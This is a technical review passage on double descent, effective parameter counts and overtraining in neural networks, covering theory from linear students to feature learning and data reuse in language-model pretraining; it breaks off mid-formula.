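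The number of weights can also exceed the number of independent adjustments by much more. A network with 15 inputs and 100 linear hidden units has 1,600 weights, but it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so 15 numbers describe any function it can compute. D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) point out in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* that such a network reaches its threshold when the number of samples equals the number of inputs, however many weights it has. An effective number of parameters is meant to count only the adjustments that matter, but researchers have defined it in several ways that give different values.

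### The handwritten digits

If every weight counted toward the parameter total, all digit networks with two or more hidden units would lie beyond the peak, and overtraining should decrease as the networks grow. Instead, overtraining was worst at intermediate sizes. Advani and Saxe plotted the errors but did not state the peak's width in the text.

In the 2017 preprint, Advani and Saxe wrote that overtraining on the digits peaks when the number of parameters matches the number of samples. The journal version changes "parameters" to "effective parameters". This is an improvement, because the original claim can't be right if all 785 weights count. But the new claim is hard to test, because neither version measures the effective number for these networks, and inferring it from the position of the peak would guarantee that the two agree.

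The effective number of parameters is probably low. Some pixels near the edges are blank in every training image, so gradient descent never changes the weights attached to them. Neighbouring pixels also tend to vary together, so the images hardly differ in many directions, and 5,000 epochs may be too few to learn the weights along those directions. If only ten directions mattered, each unit would have 11 effective weights, and the number of effective weights would match the number of training samples at about 93 units instead of 1.3.

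An experiment by Belkin and colleagues appears to support counting every weight. They trained networks on 4,000 images of digits, with ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, so training had to match 40,000 numbers. The peak lay near 40,000 weights. However, *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) notes that the second descent begins exactly where Belkin and colleagues changed how they chose the starting weights, so it may be an artefact of that change. Belkin and colleagues also ran a check with random starting weights at every size, which leaves the position of the peak in more doubt than its existence. The 2026 paper also reports double descent on CIFAR images, with the same starting scheme at every width.

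### A threshold that depends on the data

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019) measured the threshold instead of assuming that it lay at P. They compared training to packing particles into a box. At low density the particles can move until none overlap, but above a critical density the packing jams and some overlaps remain. In a network, each sample is a constraint and each parameter is a degree of freedom. Spigler and colleagues used a hinge loss, which is zero for a sample once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Their threshold N* is the smallest number of parameters at which training brings the loss to zero for every sample.

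They also derived an upper limit on N*. Suppose training gets stuck while some samples still have a positive loss. The loss must then curve upwards, or at least not downwards, in every direction in weight space. Its curvature has two parts:

- The gradients of the unfitted samples produce upward curvature, in at most as many directions as there are unfitted samples.
- The curvature of the network's own output can point either way, and in ReLU networks it points downwards in about half of all directions.

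For a network to get stuck, the upward curvature has to cancel the downward curvature, which requires at least N/2 unfitted samples. ReLU networks need only about N/4, because kinks in their loss hold the weights in place along a further 21% to 25% of directions. There are only P samples, so a network with more than 4P parameters can't get stuck, which gives N* ≤ 4P.

The limit depends on fractions that Spigler and colleagues measured and on a partly heuristic argument, so it is not a theorem. It is also loose, since for 300 samples it allows a threshold as high as 1,200 parameters. That is four times the number at which test error peaked in Advani and Saxe's student networks, although the comparison is inexact because those networks minimised squared error.

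For random inputs with random labels, N* grew in proportion to P, and changing the depth, the number of inputs or the loss made little difference. For MNIST digits sorted into odd and even, N* was much smaller and grew more slowly than P, and it might level off. Spigler and colleagues concluded that N* and P are different quantities, contrary to what some earlier studies had assumed.

The threshold was low because the digits follow a rule. Once a network has learned the rule, it needs little extra capacity to fit another image that obeys it, whereas it must memorise each random label separately. A low effective number of parameters doesn't explain the result. Spigler and colleagues defined this number as the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the predictions around the training samples. In their digit networks it equalled the number of weights minus one for each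 ReLU unit, so almost every weight counted.

In real data, redundant pixels can move the peak towards wider networks, and predictable labels can move it towards narrower ones. Spigler and colleagues removed most of the redundancy by reducing each image to the ten combinations of pixels that varied most, which hardly affected performance. Their measurements therefore don't show where the peak should lie for networks that receive all 784 pixels.

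Spigler and colleagues then measured test error in networks with five hidden layers, trained on up to 50,000 digits. As the networks grew, the error fell, rose to a sharp peak at N* and slowly fell again. When they divided network size by N*, the peaks for three different training-set sizes lined up. The peak disappeared with early stopping, where they took the lowest error reached during training instead of the final one. Early stopping made a large difference only near N*.

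Spigler and colleagues called Advani and Saxe's paper a "natural predecessor" and credited it with one of the first observations of the peak in a nonlinear model, as well as the steady improvement with size under early stopping. In the journal version of their paper, Advani and Saxe cite Spigler and colleagues for finding that overtraining is worst when the number of samples is near the number of effective parameters. This is accurate only if "effective" refers to how many samples the network can fit. For the digits, the number of effective parameters at the peak was well below the number of samples by Spigler and colleagues' own definition.

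### What a training procedure can fit

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches an average training error of at most ε, which they set to 0.1. This measure depends on the labels, the optimiser and the length of training as well as on the network. For random features with trained output weights, it equals the number of features, and in their test on images of clothing the peak followed that number.

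"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of samples it can fit, on average, with near-zero training error. The paper proposes that any change that raises this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples. When the two are close, the change may lower or raise test error.

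Their main evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on small photographs and from transformers, the networks behind modern language models, trained on translation. The peak moved towards larger networks with wrong labels, more samples, or data augmentation, which here meant training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. None of these changes adds or removes a weight, so the number of weights can't explain the shift. For some transformer sizes, the shift was large enough that training on 18,000 sentences gave worse translations than training on 4,000.

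Shorter training lowers a network's effective complexity, so the peak in Advani and Saxe's digit experiment, which trained for 5,000 epochs, may be at a greater width than it would have been after longer training. This is another reason not to expect the peak at 1.3 units.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the strongest peaks when some labels were wrong, but some networks showed a peak even with correct labels, including convolutional networks trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, networks trained with correct labels showed only a plateau. Early stopping usually removed the peak, as in Spigler and colleagues' experiments. But ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels showed a peak even at the best stopping time, so Advani and Saxe's finding that well-timed stopping prevents overfitting due to network size does not hold in every case.

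Researchers can measure effective model complexity from training error and then check whether test error peaks where expected, which avoids the circularity of inferring an effective number of parameters from the peak itself. But they have to train networks to measure it, so they can't use it to predict the peak from a network's design alone. The hypothesis is also vague, because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε and could not specify how far from the threshold a network must be before larger is reliably better. The measure works better for network size than for training time, where Stephenson and Lee's experiments count against it.

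### More than one peak

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that a single network can have two peaks as the number of samples grows. In one example, a random-feature student has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units. With very noisy labels, its test error can peak near 100 samples, where the samples equal the inputs, and again near 1,000, where they equal the trainable weights. They call these the linear and the nonlinear peak.

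Part of the hidden outputs acts like weighted sums of the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of this part comes closest to zero at 100 samples, which causes the linear peak. Another part acts like independent noise and keeps the overall eigenvalues away from zero, so the linear peak stays finite. At 1,000 samples the noise-like part reaches its own threshold, and without regularisation the error diverges.

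| | Linear peak | Nonlinear peak |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at the peak | Equal to inputs | Equal to trainable weights |
| Cause | Label noise only | Label noise and random initial weights |
| When it forms during training | Early | Late |
| Effect of weight decay, or of averaging ten networks | Small | Large |

The linear peak is most visible when the noise is stronger than the signal and the hidden units are nearly linear. d'Ascoli and colleagues saw it clearly with tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and much less clearly with ReLU units. Advani and Saxe's simulations could not have shown it, because they all used 300 samples and 15 inputs and varied only the width.

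On CIFAR-10 images with heavy label noise, the linear peak became a broad region of high error at sample counts below the number of inputs. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the number of samples at the nonlinear peak grew less than in proportion to the number of parameters, and they attribute this to real images being easier to memorise than random data. But easier memorisation should have the opposite effect, because each added parameter would then accommodate more samples, as in Spigler and colleagues' measurements.

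Further peaks can appear even in linear regression if some samples carry no information about some inputs. Suppose that 80 of 100 samples contain only inputs of type A, the other 20 contain only inputs of type B, and an experimenter adds inputs of both types in equal numbers. The student then solves two separate problems. Its error peaks at 40 inputs, when there are 20 of type B for 20 samples, and at 160 inputs, when there are 80 of type A for 80 samples, but not at 100 inputs, when the total numbers of inputs and samples are equal.

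Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, derived a general rule for locating the peaks in such cases. The rule starts from a table of which samples vary along which directions, and pairs as many samples as possible with directions along which they vary. Earlier studies had mostly produced extra peaks deliberately, for example by giving groups of inputs very different variances. If every sample varies in every direction and all samples share the same eigenvectors, only the usual peak remains, even if the variances are very unequal.

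The rule also covers data augmentation. Huang and colleagues found additional peaks when they trained on five copies of each sample, with the inputs in each copy randomly reordered within blocks of two or three. Mixing real gene-expression data with a generative network's synthetic data, which varied in fewer directions, produced two peaks. Copies and synthetic samples don't count in full, so the number of samples can be as misleading as the number of parameters.

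### One axis or two

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, questioned whether the second descent contradicts the textbook U-shaped curve. They re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks. In one, Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more trees. The second descent began exactly at this change of method. When Curth and colleagues started averaging earlier, the peak moved or vanished. They found the same pattern in boosting, which builds a predictor from many small trees in sequence.

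Linear regression on random features has no such visible change, but Curth and colleagues argue that the pseudo-inverse solution introduces one. Up to P features, each new feature gives the student another direction to fit. Beyond P, the student still fits only P directions, and new features improve them. Curth and colleagues proved that the student's predictions equal those of ordinary least squares on P directions extracted from the inputs without using the labels. They could move the peak, remove it or create several by fitting only a chosen number of the strongest directions while adding features.

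This agrees closely with Advani and Saxe's explanation, in which the number of active directions stops growing at P and the eigengap then widens. For the students they studied, the peak still falls at P = N, because unregularised gradient descent eventually fits every active direction. To move the peak, Curth and colleagues had to discard weak directions, which is a form of regularisation.

Curth and colleagues also proposed a new effective number of parameters. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s(x)·y, where the weights s(x) depend on the input x. Label noise of variance σ_ε² then gives the prediction a variance of σ_ε²‖s(x)‖². The effective number is the number of training samples, P, times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over a set of inputs, so it can differ between training inputs and new ones. For a method that averages the k nearest samples, it is P/k.

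For Advani and Saxe's linear student, the effective number of parameters on new inputs follows from the fitted-noise term in the late-time error. It is PN/(P − N) when N < P and P²/(N − P) when N > P. The table shows the values for 300 samples.

| Weights | Effective number on training inputs | Effective number on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 33 |
| 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 300 | 300 | infinite |
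| 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 33 |

Measured by its effective number of parameters on new inputs, a student with 3,000 weights is no more complex than one with 30. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double-descent curves became U-shaped. This is partly by construction, because the effective number contains the same noise term that causes the peak. The measure explains why error can fall beyond the threshold, but someone who varies the number of features will still see the peak.

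A different measure, effective dimensionality, counts the directions in weight space that the training data strongly determine. A direction in which the training loss has curvature λ contributes λ/(λ + z), where z is a chosen constant. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that effective dimensionality tracks test error well among models with almost no training error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that effective dimensionality falls as parameters are added beyond the number of samples, and illustrates double descent with a linear model and a ResNet-18.

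Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality does not fall in linear regression, and they are right about Advani and Saxe's student. The nonzero eigenvalues always add up to about P and become more equal as N grows, which raises effective dimensionality. With 300 samples and z = 1, it rises from about 115 at 300 weights towards 150 in very large students, while the fitted noise shrinks. Whether effective dimensionality falls must therefore depend on how the inputs are constructed.

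Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded neural networks from their claim. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) uses their work to caution that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models too. The measure Curth and colleagues propose is hard to apply to a trained network because the network's predictions are not obviously a weighted sum of its training labels.

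Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, got around this by treating each training step as approximately linear and adding up the steps. With squared error, this expresses the predictions as a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term from the initial weights. In a test on 1,000 digits, the approximation error was negligible when the steps were small. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs. Double descent coincided with a gap between the effective number of parameters on training inputs and on new inputs.

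This extends the measure to neural networks, but it doesn't show that their second descent comes from switching between two kinds of complexity. The CIFAR experiments in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* rule out one simple version of that idea, because double descent appeared even though narrow and wide networks used the same initialisation scheme. Gradient descent might still cause an implicit switch at the threshold, as the pseudo-inverse does in linear regression. But training the first layer changes the directions available to the output weights, so the proof for fixed features no longer applies.

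## What changes when the first layer is trained

Advani and Saxe's explanation of why wide networks resist overtraining requires a fixed first layer, so that the modes and their eigenvalues stay constant throughout training. If the first layer is also trained, the hidden outputs change at every step, so the modes rotate, their eigenvalues shift, and a direction that is frozen at one step may become active at the next. In Advani and Saxe's simulation with both layers trained, the error peak still appeared where the number of weights equalled the number of samples, but their derivation does not explain why.

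How much the hidden outputs change depends largely on the initial weights. For example, a student with one input and one hidden unit might predict a·w·x when the correct answer is x. If a starts at 100 and w at 0, training only has to move w to 0.01, and a barely changes. The prediction is then practically a linear function of the weights throughout training. If a and w both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1, and the effect of a small change in w on the prediction grows tenfold.

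Researchers call the first kind of training lazy. A lazily trained network behaves like a linear student whose inputs are the sensitivities of the output to each weight at the start of training. In feature learning, the first-layer weights change enough to alter what the hidden units respond to. Advani and Saxe note in the journal version that the frozen subspace result applies directly to lazy training, but that networks which learn features can behave very differently and often perform better.

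### Deep linear networks

Advani and Saxe solved one case in which every layer learns, the deep linear network. It has several layers of weights and no nonlinear units, but its training equations are nonlinear because the layers' weights multiply each other.

They assumed that training starts from small weights and that each layer after the first passes on a single signal, multiplied by some strength. Let u be the product of these strengths and zᵢ the first-layer weight along mode i of the inputs. The student's overall weight along the mode is then u·zᵢ. With one hidden layer, training follows

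τ dzᵢ/dt = u λᵢ(mᵢ − u zᵢ),

τ du/dt = Σᵢ zᵢ λᵢ(mᵢ − u zᵢ),

where mᵢ = z̄ᵢ + ε̃ᵢ/√λᵢ is the weight at which a student without hidden layers would end. The first equation is the shallow student's, multiplied by a global speed u that all modes share. More layers change only the equation for u. A network with N inputs therefore needs N + 1 equations at any depth, and simulations of networks with different depths, started from small random weights, closely followed them.

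Training ends when u·zᵢ equals mᵢ in every active mode, so with small initial weights the late-time error is the same as the shallow student's. The number of hidden units does not appear in the equations, so widening such a network does not move or lower the peak.

Fast training and small initial weights conflict because this global speed limits every mode until u grows. The length of the delay depends on depth. With one hidden layer, u grows exponentially at first, so making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the delay by a fixed amount. With two hidden layers, the same change makes the delay about ten times longer, and with three, about a hundred times longer.

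Large initial weights are not a solution when samples are scarce. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, zᵢ never changes, but the prediction depends on u·zᵢ, and u grows during training. A deep linear student therefore amplifies its initial weights in this frozen subspace, whereas a shallow student leaves them unchanged.

### Extra width when each example appears once

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Advani, Saxe and colleagues removed overtraining from the problem by giving the student a fresh example at every step. They compared the student's number of hidden units, K, with the teacher's, M, because they considered the ratio of parameters to samples poorly justified for nonlinear functions.

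When only the first layer learned and every output weight stayed at 1, the final error rose with the number of surplus units. For units with an S-shaped response and small steps of size η, the error beyond the noise in new labels is proportional to

ησ_ε²(K − M + M/√3).

Each surplus student unit has no teacher unit to match, so it fits only noise and contributes √3 times as much error as a matched unit. With a teacher of four units, a student of eight has 2.7 times the error of a student of four. Linear and ReLU students showed the same kind of increase, and weight decay did not help any student larger than its teacher.

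Training both layers changed the result. With S-shaped units, larger students had lower errors. Several student units copied the same teacher unit, and their output weights added up to the teacher's, so the student averaged several noisy estimates. With linear or ReLU units, the error stayed the same as the student grew. A linear student with its output weights fixed at 1/K had a lower error than one with both layers trained from small weights. Training both layers could have stayed at that better solution if it had started there, but it never reached it from a random start.

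These errors arise because each noisy example disturbs the weights, which is a different cause from that of the peak. They are proportional to the step size, so they vanish in Advani and Saxe's theory, where the steps are infinitely small. When Goldt and colleagues reused a finite training set, large sets gave the same pattern, but with smaller sets the best nonlinear student was larger than its teacher even when only the first layer learned. Their study is good evidence that the effect of extra weights depends on where they are and which of them learn, but it can't show whether a wide network overtrains.

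### Learning first, overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied feature learning on a fixed dataset. Their student predicts

(1/Nh) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where σ is a nonlinear function and each vector of first-layer weights wᵢ always has length 1. The labels depend on a single direction in the space of inputs, plus noise. Learning the feature means turning the vectors wᵢ towards that direction.

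They describe size by the ratio n/(md), the number of samples per first-layer weight, where n is the number of samples, m the number of hidden units and d the number of inputs. Most of their examples have a ratio of 0.3, so the networks are overparameterised. The ratio is practically the same as Advani and Saxe's α with both layers counted, since there are few output weights by comparison.

When the output weights aᵢ start at a size independent of the width, training goes through three stages. Time is scaled so that learning the feature takes about one unit at any width.

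1. At times of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the teacher's direction. Training error and test error fall together, and the output weights stay small.
2. Between times of order 1 and times of order Nh, the output weights grow. Training error falls slowly, while test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order Nh, the network starts to fit the noise. Training error goes to zero and test error rises. The hidden units also turn away from the teacher's direction, until their overlap with it is only of order 1/√Nh.

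The delay in fitting noise comes from the output weights. By a theorem Bartlett proved in 1996, the network's ability to fit random labels is at most proportional to the average size of the output weights divided by √Nh. Fitting the noise therefore requires output weights of order √Nh, which is about 10 for 100 units and 100 for 10,000. When the labels are pure noise, the output weights grow roughly as t/√Nh, so reaching that size takes a time proportional to Nh. The rest of the network adjusts much faster, so at any moment it is nearly in the state it would have reached if the output weights had always had their current size.

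The third stage has no counterpart in the linear model. Overtraining a linear student adds noise to its weights, but the student keeps what it has learned of the teacher's rule. Montanari and Urbani's network also loses the rule, which they call feature unlearning, and its test error ends at the level of a method whose features don't depend on the data.

Montanari and Urbani approximated the error on each training sample, which is a complicated random function of the weights, by a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. They then applied dynamical mean-field theory, first letting the numbers of samples and inputs go to infinity and then the width. Ordinary networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few samples at each step, matched the theory well on pure noise. When time was divided by Nh and the output weights by √Nh, the curves for different widths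 nearly coincided. They also ran such networks, with 200 inputs, on labels that followed a rule, and report that the approximation describes real networks well.

Without the approximation, Advani and Saxe proved a much weaker result. It guarantees a small gap between test and training error only at times well below the fourth root of Nh, which for 10,000 hidden units means times of order 10 instead of 10,000. They also could not determine exactly how long the overfitting stage lasts.

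The comparison between widths holds the ratio of parameters to samples fixed, so a network with twice as many hidden units also has twice as many samples. Overfitting starts later in larger networks under this condition, but widening a network without adding data may not delay overfitting by the same amount.

### The peak survives, but weights do not locate it

Montanari and Urbani's stages describe training over time at a given ratio. The most informative theory of the peak is in Martin, Biroli and Bach's *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. In their model, each hidden unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs, and only the first layer is trained. The teacher and the student both have a number of units proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of samples grows as d².

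This scaling follows from what such a network can represent. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, the output depends on W only through the d × d matrix WWᵀ. Many different sets of weights give the same WWᵀ, so the student can at best recover the teacher's matrix, not its individual weights. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 independent entries, so recovering a teacher whose width is proportional to d takes on the order of d² samples.

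Martin and colleagues found that, with weight decay, the trained student can be described by adding a random symmetric matrix to the teacher's matrix, lowering every eigenvalue by the same amount, and keeping the largest positive ones, at most one per hidden unit. The variance of the random matrix is proportional to the student's test error plus a term for label noise, and inversely proportional to the number of samples. As in the random-feature model, the part of the rule that the student gets wrong acts like extra noise.

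With strong label noise, the final test error showed double descent as the number of samples grew. With very weak weight decay, the peak appeared at the interpolation threshold, which here is the largest number of samples the student can fit exactly. More weight decay lowered the peak. With weak label noise, the final test error had no peak, although test error could still rise during training, even with noiseless labels.

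The number of weights does not determine the threshold. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the teacher has 30 hidden units. With noiseless labels, the threshold is the number of samples at which the data first single out one solution. Their formula gives about 3,775 samples for any student with at least 65 units, even though a student with 65 units has 6,500 weights and one with 100 units has 10,000. Leaving out redundant weights would still give too high a count for the larger student, whose matrix contains 5,050 independent numbers. The threshold is lower than this because a sum of squares can't produce negative eigenvalues, which rules out many matrices that would otherwise fit the data. It also depends on the teacher's width and, with noisy labels, on the amount of noise.

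In random-feature students, late-time error keeps falling as width increases beyond the peak. In the quadratic network with weight decay, the final solution instead stops depending on width once the student is wide enough. Without weight decay or label noise, a smaller student can have an advantage. Martin and colleagues conjecture, from many simulations, that a student with exactly 30 units would recover the teacher in the example from about 2,550 samples, while students with 65 or more would need the full 3,775.

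The derivation is not rigorous, because it replaces the products of inputs with Gaussian random matrices and assumes that, with weight decay, the early part of training eventually stops having an effect. Simulations with 100 inputs nevertheless agreed with it very closely. A better reason for caution is that the labels are a linear function of the matrix WWᵀ, which makes this network more like linear regression than a ReLU network is. For ReLU networks that learn features, the evidence for the peak still comes from experiments.

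### Frozen directions and initial weights

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, describe the frozen subspace of an overparameterised linear student as a lasting memory. If a brief push shifts the weights during training, a fraction 1 − α of the shift is permanent, even when each training step uses only a random subset of the data. They present this memory as the reason overparameterised networks generalise, but it preserves good and bad initial weights equally.

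When the first layer is trained, part of the frozen subspace stays exactly frozen. Without weight decay, the first-layer weights never change along directions in which no training sample has any component, such as the blank pixels in the digit images. This holds for any network with a fully connected first layer.

The larger frozen subspace, of dimension Nh − P in the hidden layer, no longer exists once the first layer is trained. At each moment the training error still responds to at most P directions in weight space, one for each sample. But these directions turn as the features change, so the weights can move in many more than P directions over the course of training. The protection that Montanari and Urbani found comes from the slow growth of the output weights, not from a growing eigengap.

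Small initial weights remain important, partly for the same reason as in the linear model. In the quadratic network without weight decay, the final error again depended strongly on the size of the initial weights below the interpolation threshold and not at all above it. Weight decay removed the dependence. The result above the threshold is a conjecture, but it agreed well with simulations at several initial weight sizes.

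Feature learning gives a second reason to start with small weights. When the output weights in Montanari and Urbani's network start at order √Nh, the network can already fit noise if those weights are large enough, and it skips most or all of the feature-learning stage. In one of their examples, the rule has a variance of 1.07 and the noise a variance of 0.09, an SNR of about 12. A linear function of the inputs captures 0.90 of the rule's variance. A network with small output weights learns the whole rule and reaches a test error of 0.09. By their formula, a network with large output weights learns only the linear part, and its test error stops improving at 0.26 or more. Its first-layer weights still change considerably, but at right angles to the teacher's direction, so the change doesn't help it learn the rule.

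Advani and Saxe divided the sum of hidden outputs by √Nh instead of Nh. In their convention, initial output weights of order 1 are already large enough to produce the worse outcome, and the better one requires weights of about 1/√Nh, or 0.01 for 10,000 hidden units. Their advice to start with small weights therefore holds for feature learning, and it matters even when the labels are almost clean.

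### When to stop

Early stopping also remains useful, and in Montanari and Urbani's model the stopping time is easier to choose. In a linear student, different modes have different best stopping times, so any single choice is a compromise. A wide network that learns features reaches nearly its lowest error at the end of the first stage and stays there until times of order Nh, so stopping late does little harm unless it is very late. If training continues until every label fits, the network loses the features it learned.

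An early fall in training error is also better evidence that there is something to learn than it is in the linear model. An overparameterised linear student quickly reduces its training error even on pure noise. In Montanari and Urbani's model with small initial weights, training error on pure noise hardly changes until times of order Nh, but it falls almost at once when the data follow a real rule.

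In the quadratic network, learning and overfitting happen on the same time scale, so feature learning does not always give a long period in which it is safe to stop training. Martin and colleagues point to several differences from Montanari and Urbani's model that could explain this. Their units have no linear part, which makes the teacher's directions harder to find at first. Their teacher has many directions instead of one. They also let the width grow together with the number of inputs, whereas Montanari and Urbani took the limit of infinite width last. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which model better predicts when to stop training a practical network.

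## Can the ratio guide the choice of a model?

Advani and Saxe suggested that, in practice, successful networks usually have more parameters than samples and learn from labels with little noise. Under those conditions, the largest network did best in their simulations and on handwritten digits, even without early stopping. They concluded that larger models do not generalise worse if the initial weights are small, and that their only drawback is the extra computation. This favours starting with a large model and later removing the weights it does not need, which is called pruning.

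For the ratio of parameters to samples they had one practical example, VGG. They did not measure the label noise in practical datasets.

### Parameters per image and per token

VGG has 129 parameters per training image, so it is overparameterised if we count images. But it has a separate output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If every output counts as a number to match, as in Belkin and colleagues' experiment with ten digits, VGG has to match 1.2 billion numbers with only 0.13 parameters for each, which makes it underparameterised. Neither count is obviously right, because the outputs for one image are not independent.

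Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The standard recipe for using computation efficiently uses about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Developers who want a model that needs little computation to run train a smaller one for longer, on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. If each token is a sample, α is about 20 in the first case and up to 2,000 in the second, so neither model is overparameterised.

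Tokens are not independent samples, however. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and a context, so another mention of flour halfway through a bread recipe adds little information. Suppose documents have 1,000 tokens each and each document counts as one sample. A model with 20 tokens per parameter then has 50 parameters per sample, while one with 2,000 tokens per parameter still has two samples per parameter. The appropriate unit probably lies between a token and a document, a range too wide to tell which side of the threshold most models are on.

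Documents also overlap. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that even carefully deduplicated collections keep near-copies and reworded templates. To measure the harm from exact repeats, they trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, taking 90% of the training tokens from unrepeated documents and 10% from a small pool repeated many times. Pools of intermediate size did the most damage. For the largest model, the worst pool had about 4.5 million tokens, each repeated about 155 times, and the model did only as well as one trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the computation.

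The ratio of parameters to repeated tokens does not seem to determine the worst case, because the ratio at the worst case differed between models. It was about 680 for the smallest model and 76 for the largest, though both figures are rough because the peaks were broad.

### Noise and initial weights

Language does not meet the condition of little noise. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model cannot predict the next token with certainty. The usual loss for a language model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of models trained without deliberate repeats and estimated that the loss would level off at 2.365 with unlimited computation. This is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. Their largest model had a loss of about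 3.0 in the worst case, so this floor accounted for more than three quarters of its loss. The exact floor is uncertain because the curve was fitted to only six training runs.

A language model that memorises which continuation happened to follow a sentence has fitted noise, just as a student network does when it fits a wrong label. Image classification is closer to Advani and Saxe's low-noise condition, since most photographs in a good dataset have one correct label. Even there, the noise level at which large networks lose their advantage depends on the task.

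Practitioners can choose the initial weights, but common choices are not necessarily small. Kim and colleagues started their language models with weights whose variance was inversely proportional to the width. In a simple network, this keeps the size of the initial outputs roughly constant as the width grows. In Advani and Saxe's convention, it corresponds to output weights of order 1, which are large by the standard of Montanari and Urbani's theory of feature learning. Weight decay reduces this problem by gradually erasing the initial weights.

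### Why a single pass is safe

Developers have usually trained large language models on each text only once. A single pass rules out overtraining, as Advani and Saxe noted, because the gradient from examples that have not yet influenced the weights equals, on average, the gradient of the test error.

On a second pass through the training data, the weights already depend on the noise in each example. The model can now reduce its training error by memorising that noise, and the gradient no longer points towards lower test error on average.

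A single pass through the data also removes the usual cause of a peak in test error, because the model never trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples until it fits them exactly. A large model can still generalise poorly, however. Goldt and colleagues found that large learning steps add noise to the weights even when every example is new.

Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models or vision transformers improve with size. They suggest that regularisation, including early stopping and the noise in stochastic gradient descent, may be the reason. They regard double descent as an edge case that practitioners rarely need to fix, though useful for testing broader theories. For language models, training on each example only once is at least as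 plausible an explanation. The absence of double descent in those studies is therefore weak evidence about what happens when data are reused.

### When language models reuse their data

Reuse is becoming more important because computation is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining, the main phase of training on general text, grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%.

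Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. In the language-model experiments of *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), repeated data were worth nearly as much as fresh data for up to about five epochs. With more repeats, overtraining returns. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens. Validation loss, the loss on held-out text, was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs, though training loss kept falling after that. Larger models reached their lowest validation loss in fewer epochs.

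Larger models can overfit more even when the length of training is tuned. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with the customary weight decay of 0.1 and chose the best number of epochs for each size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Advani and Saxe saw no such effect when they stopped training at the best time. The larger model was wider but had fewer layers, which may explain part of the result.

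Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of epochs together for each model.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell with every increase in size. On the curve fitted by Kim and colleagues, it falls from about 3.60 at 300 million parameters to 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and approaches 3.43 for an infinitely large model. This agrees with the linear theory, in which optimal weight decay removes the peak. But when they used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, larger models were no longer consistently better. The linear theory does not predict this, because its best penalty depends only on the SNR.

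Weight decay can matter more than model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Tuning weight decay jointly with the other settings lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. A well-regularised model with more than five times as many parameters reached 3.35, so the extra parameters lowered the loss by only another 0.07. They also found that less data hurt large models more than small ones, even with strong weight decay.

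The ratio may help in setting weight decay, though the evidence conflicts. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16 when the model and the dataset grew in proportion. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tested many settings for 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of epochs. They found that the best weight decay was roughly proportional to

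N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87,

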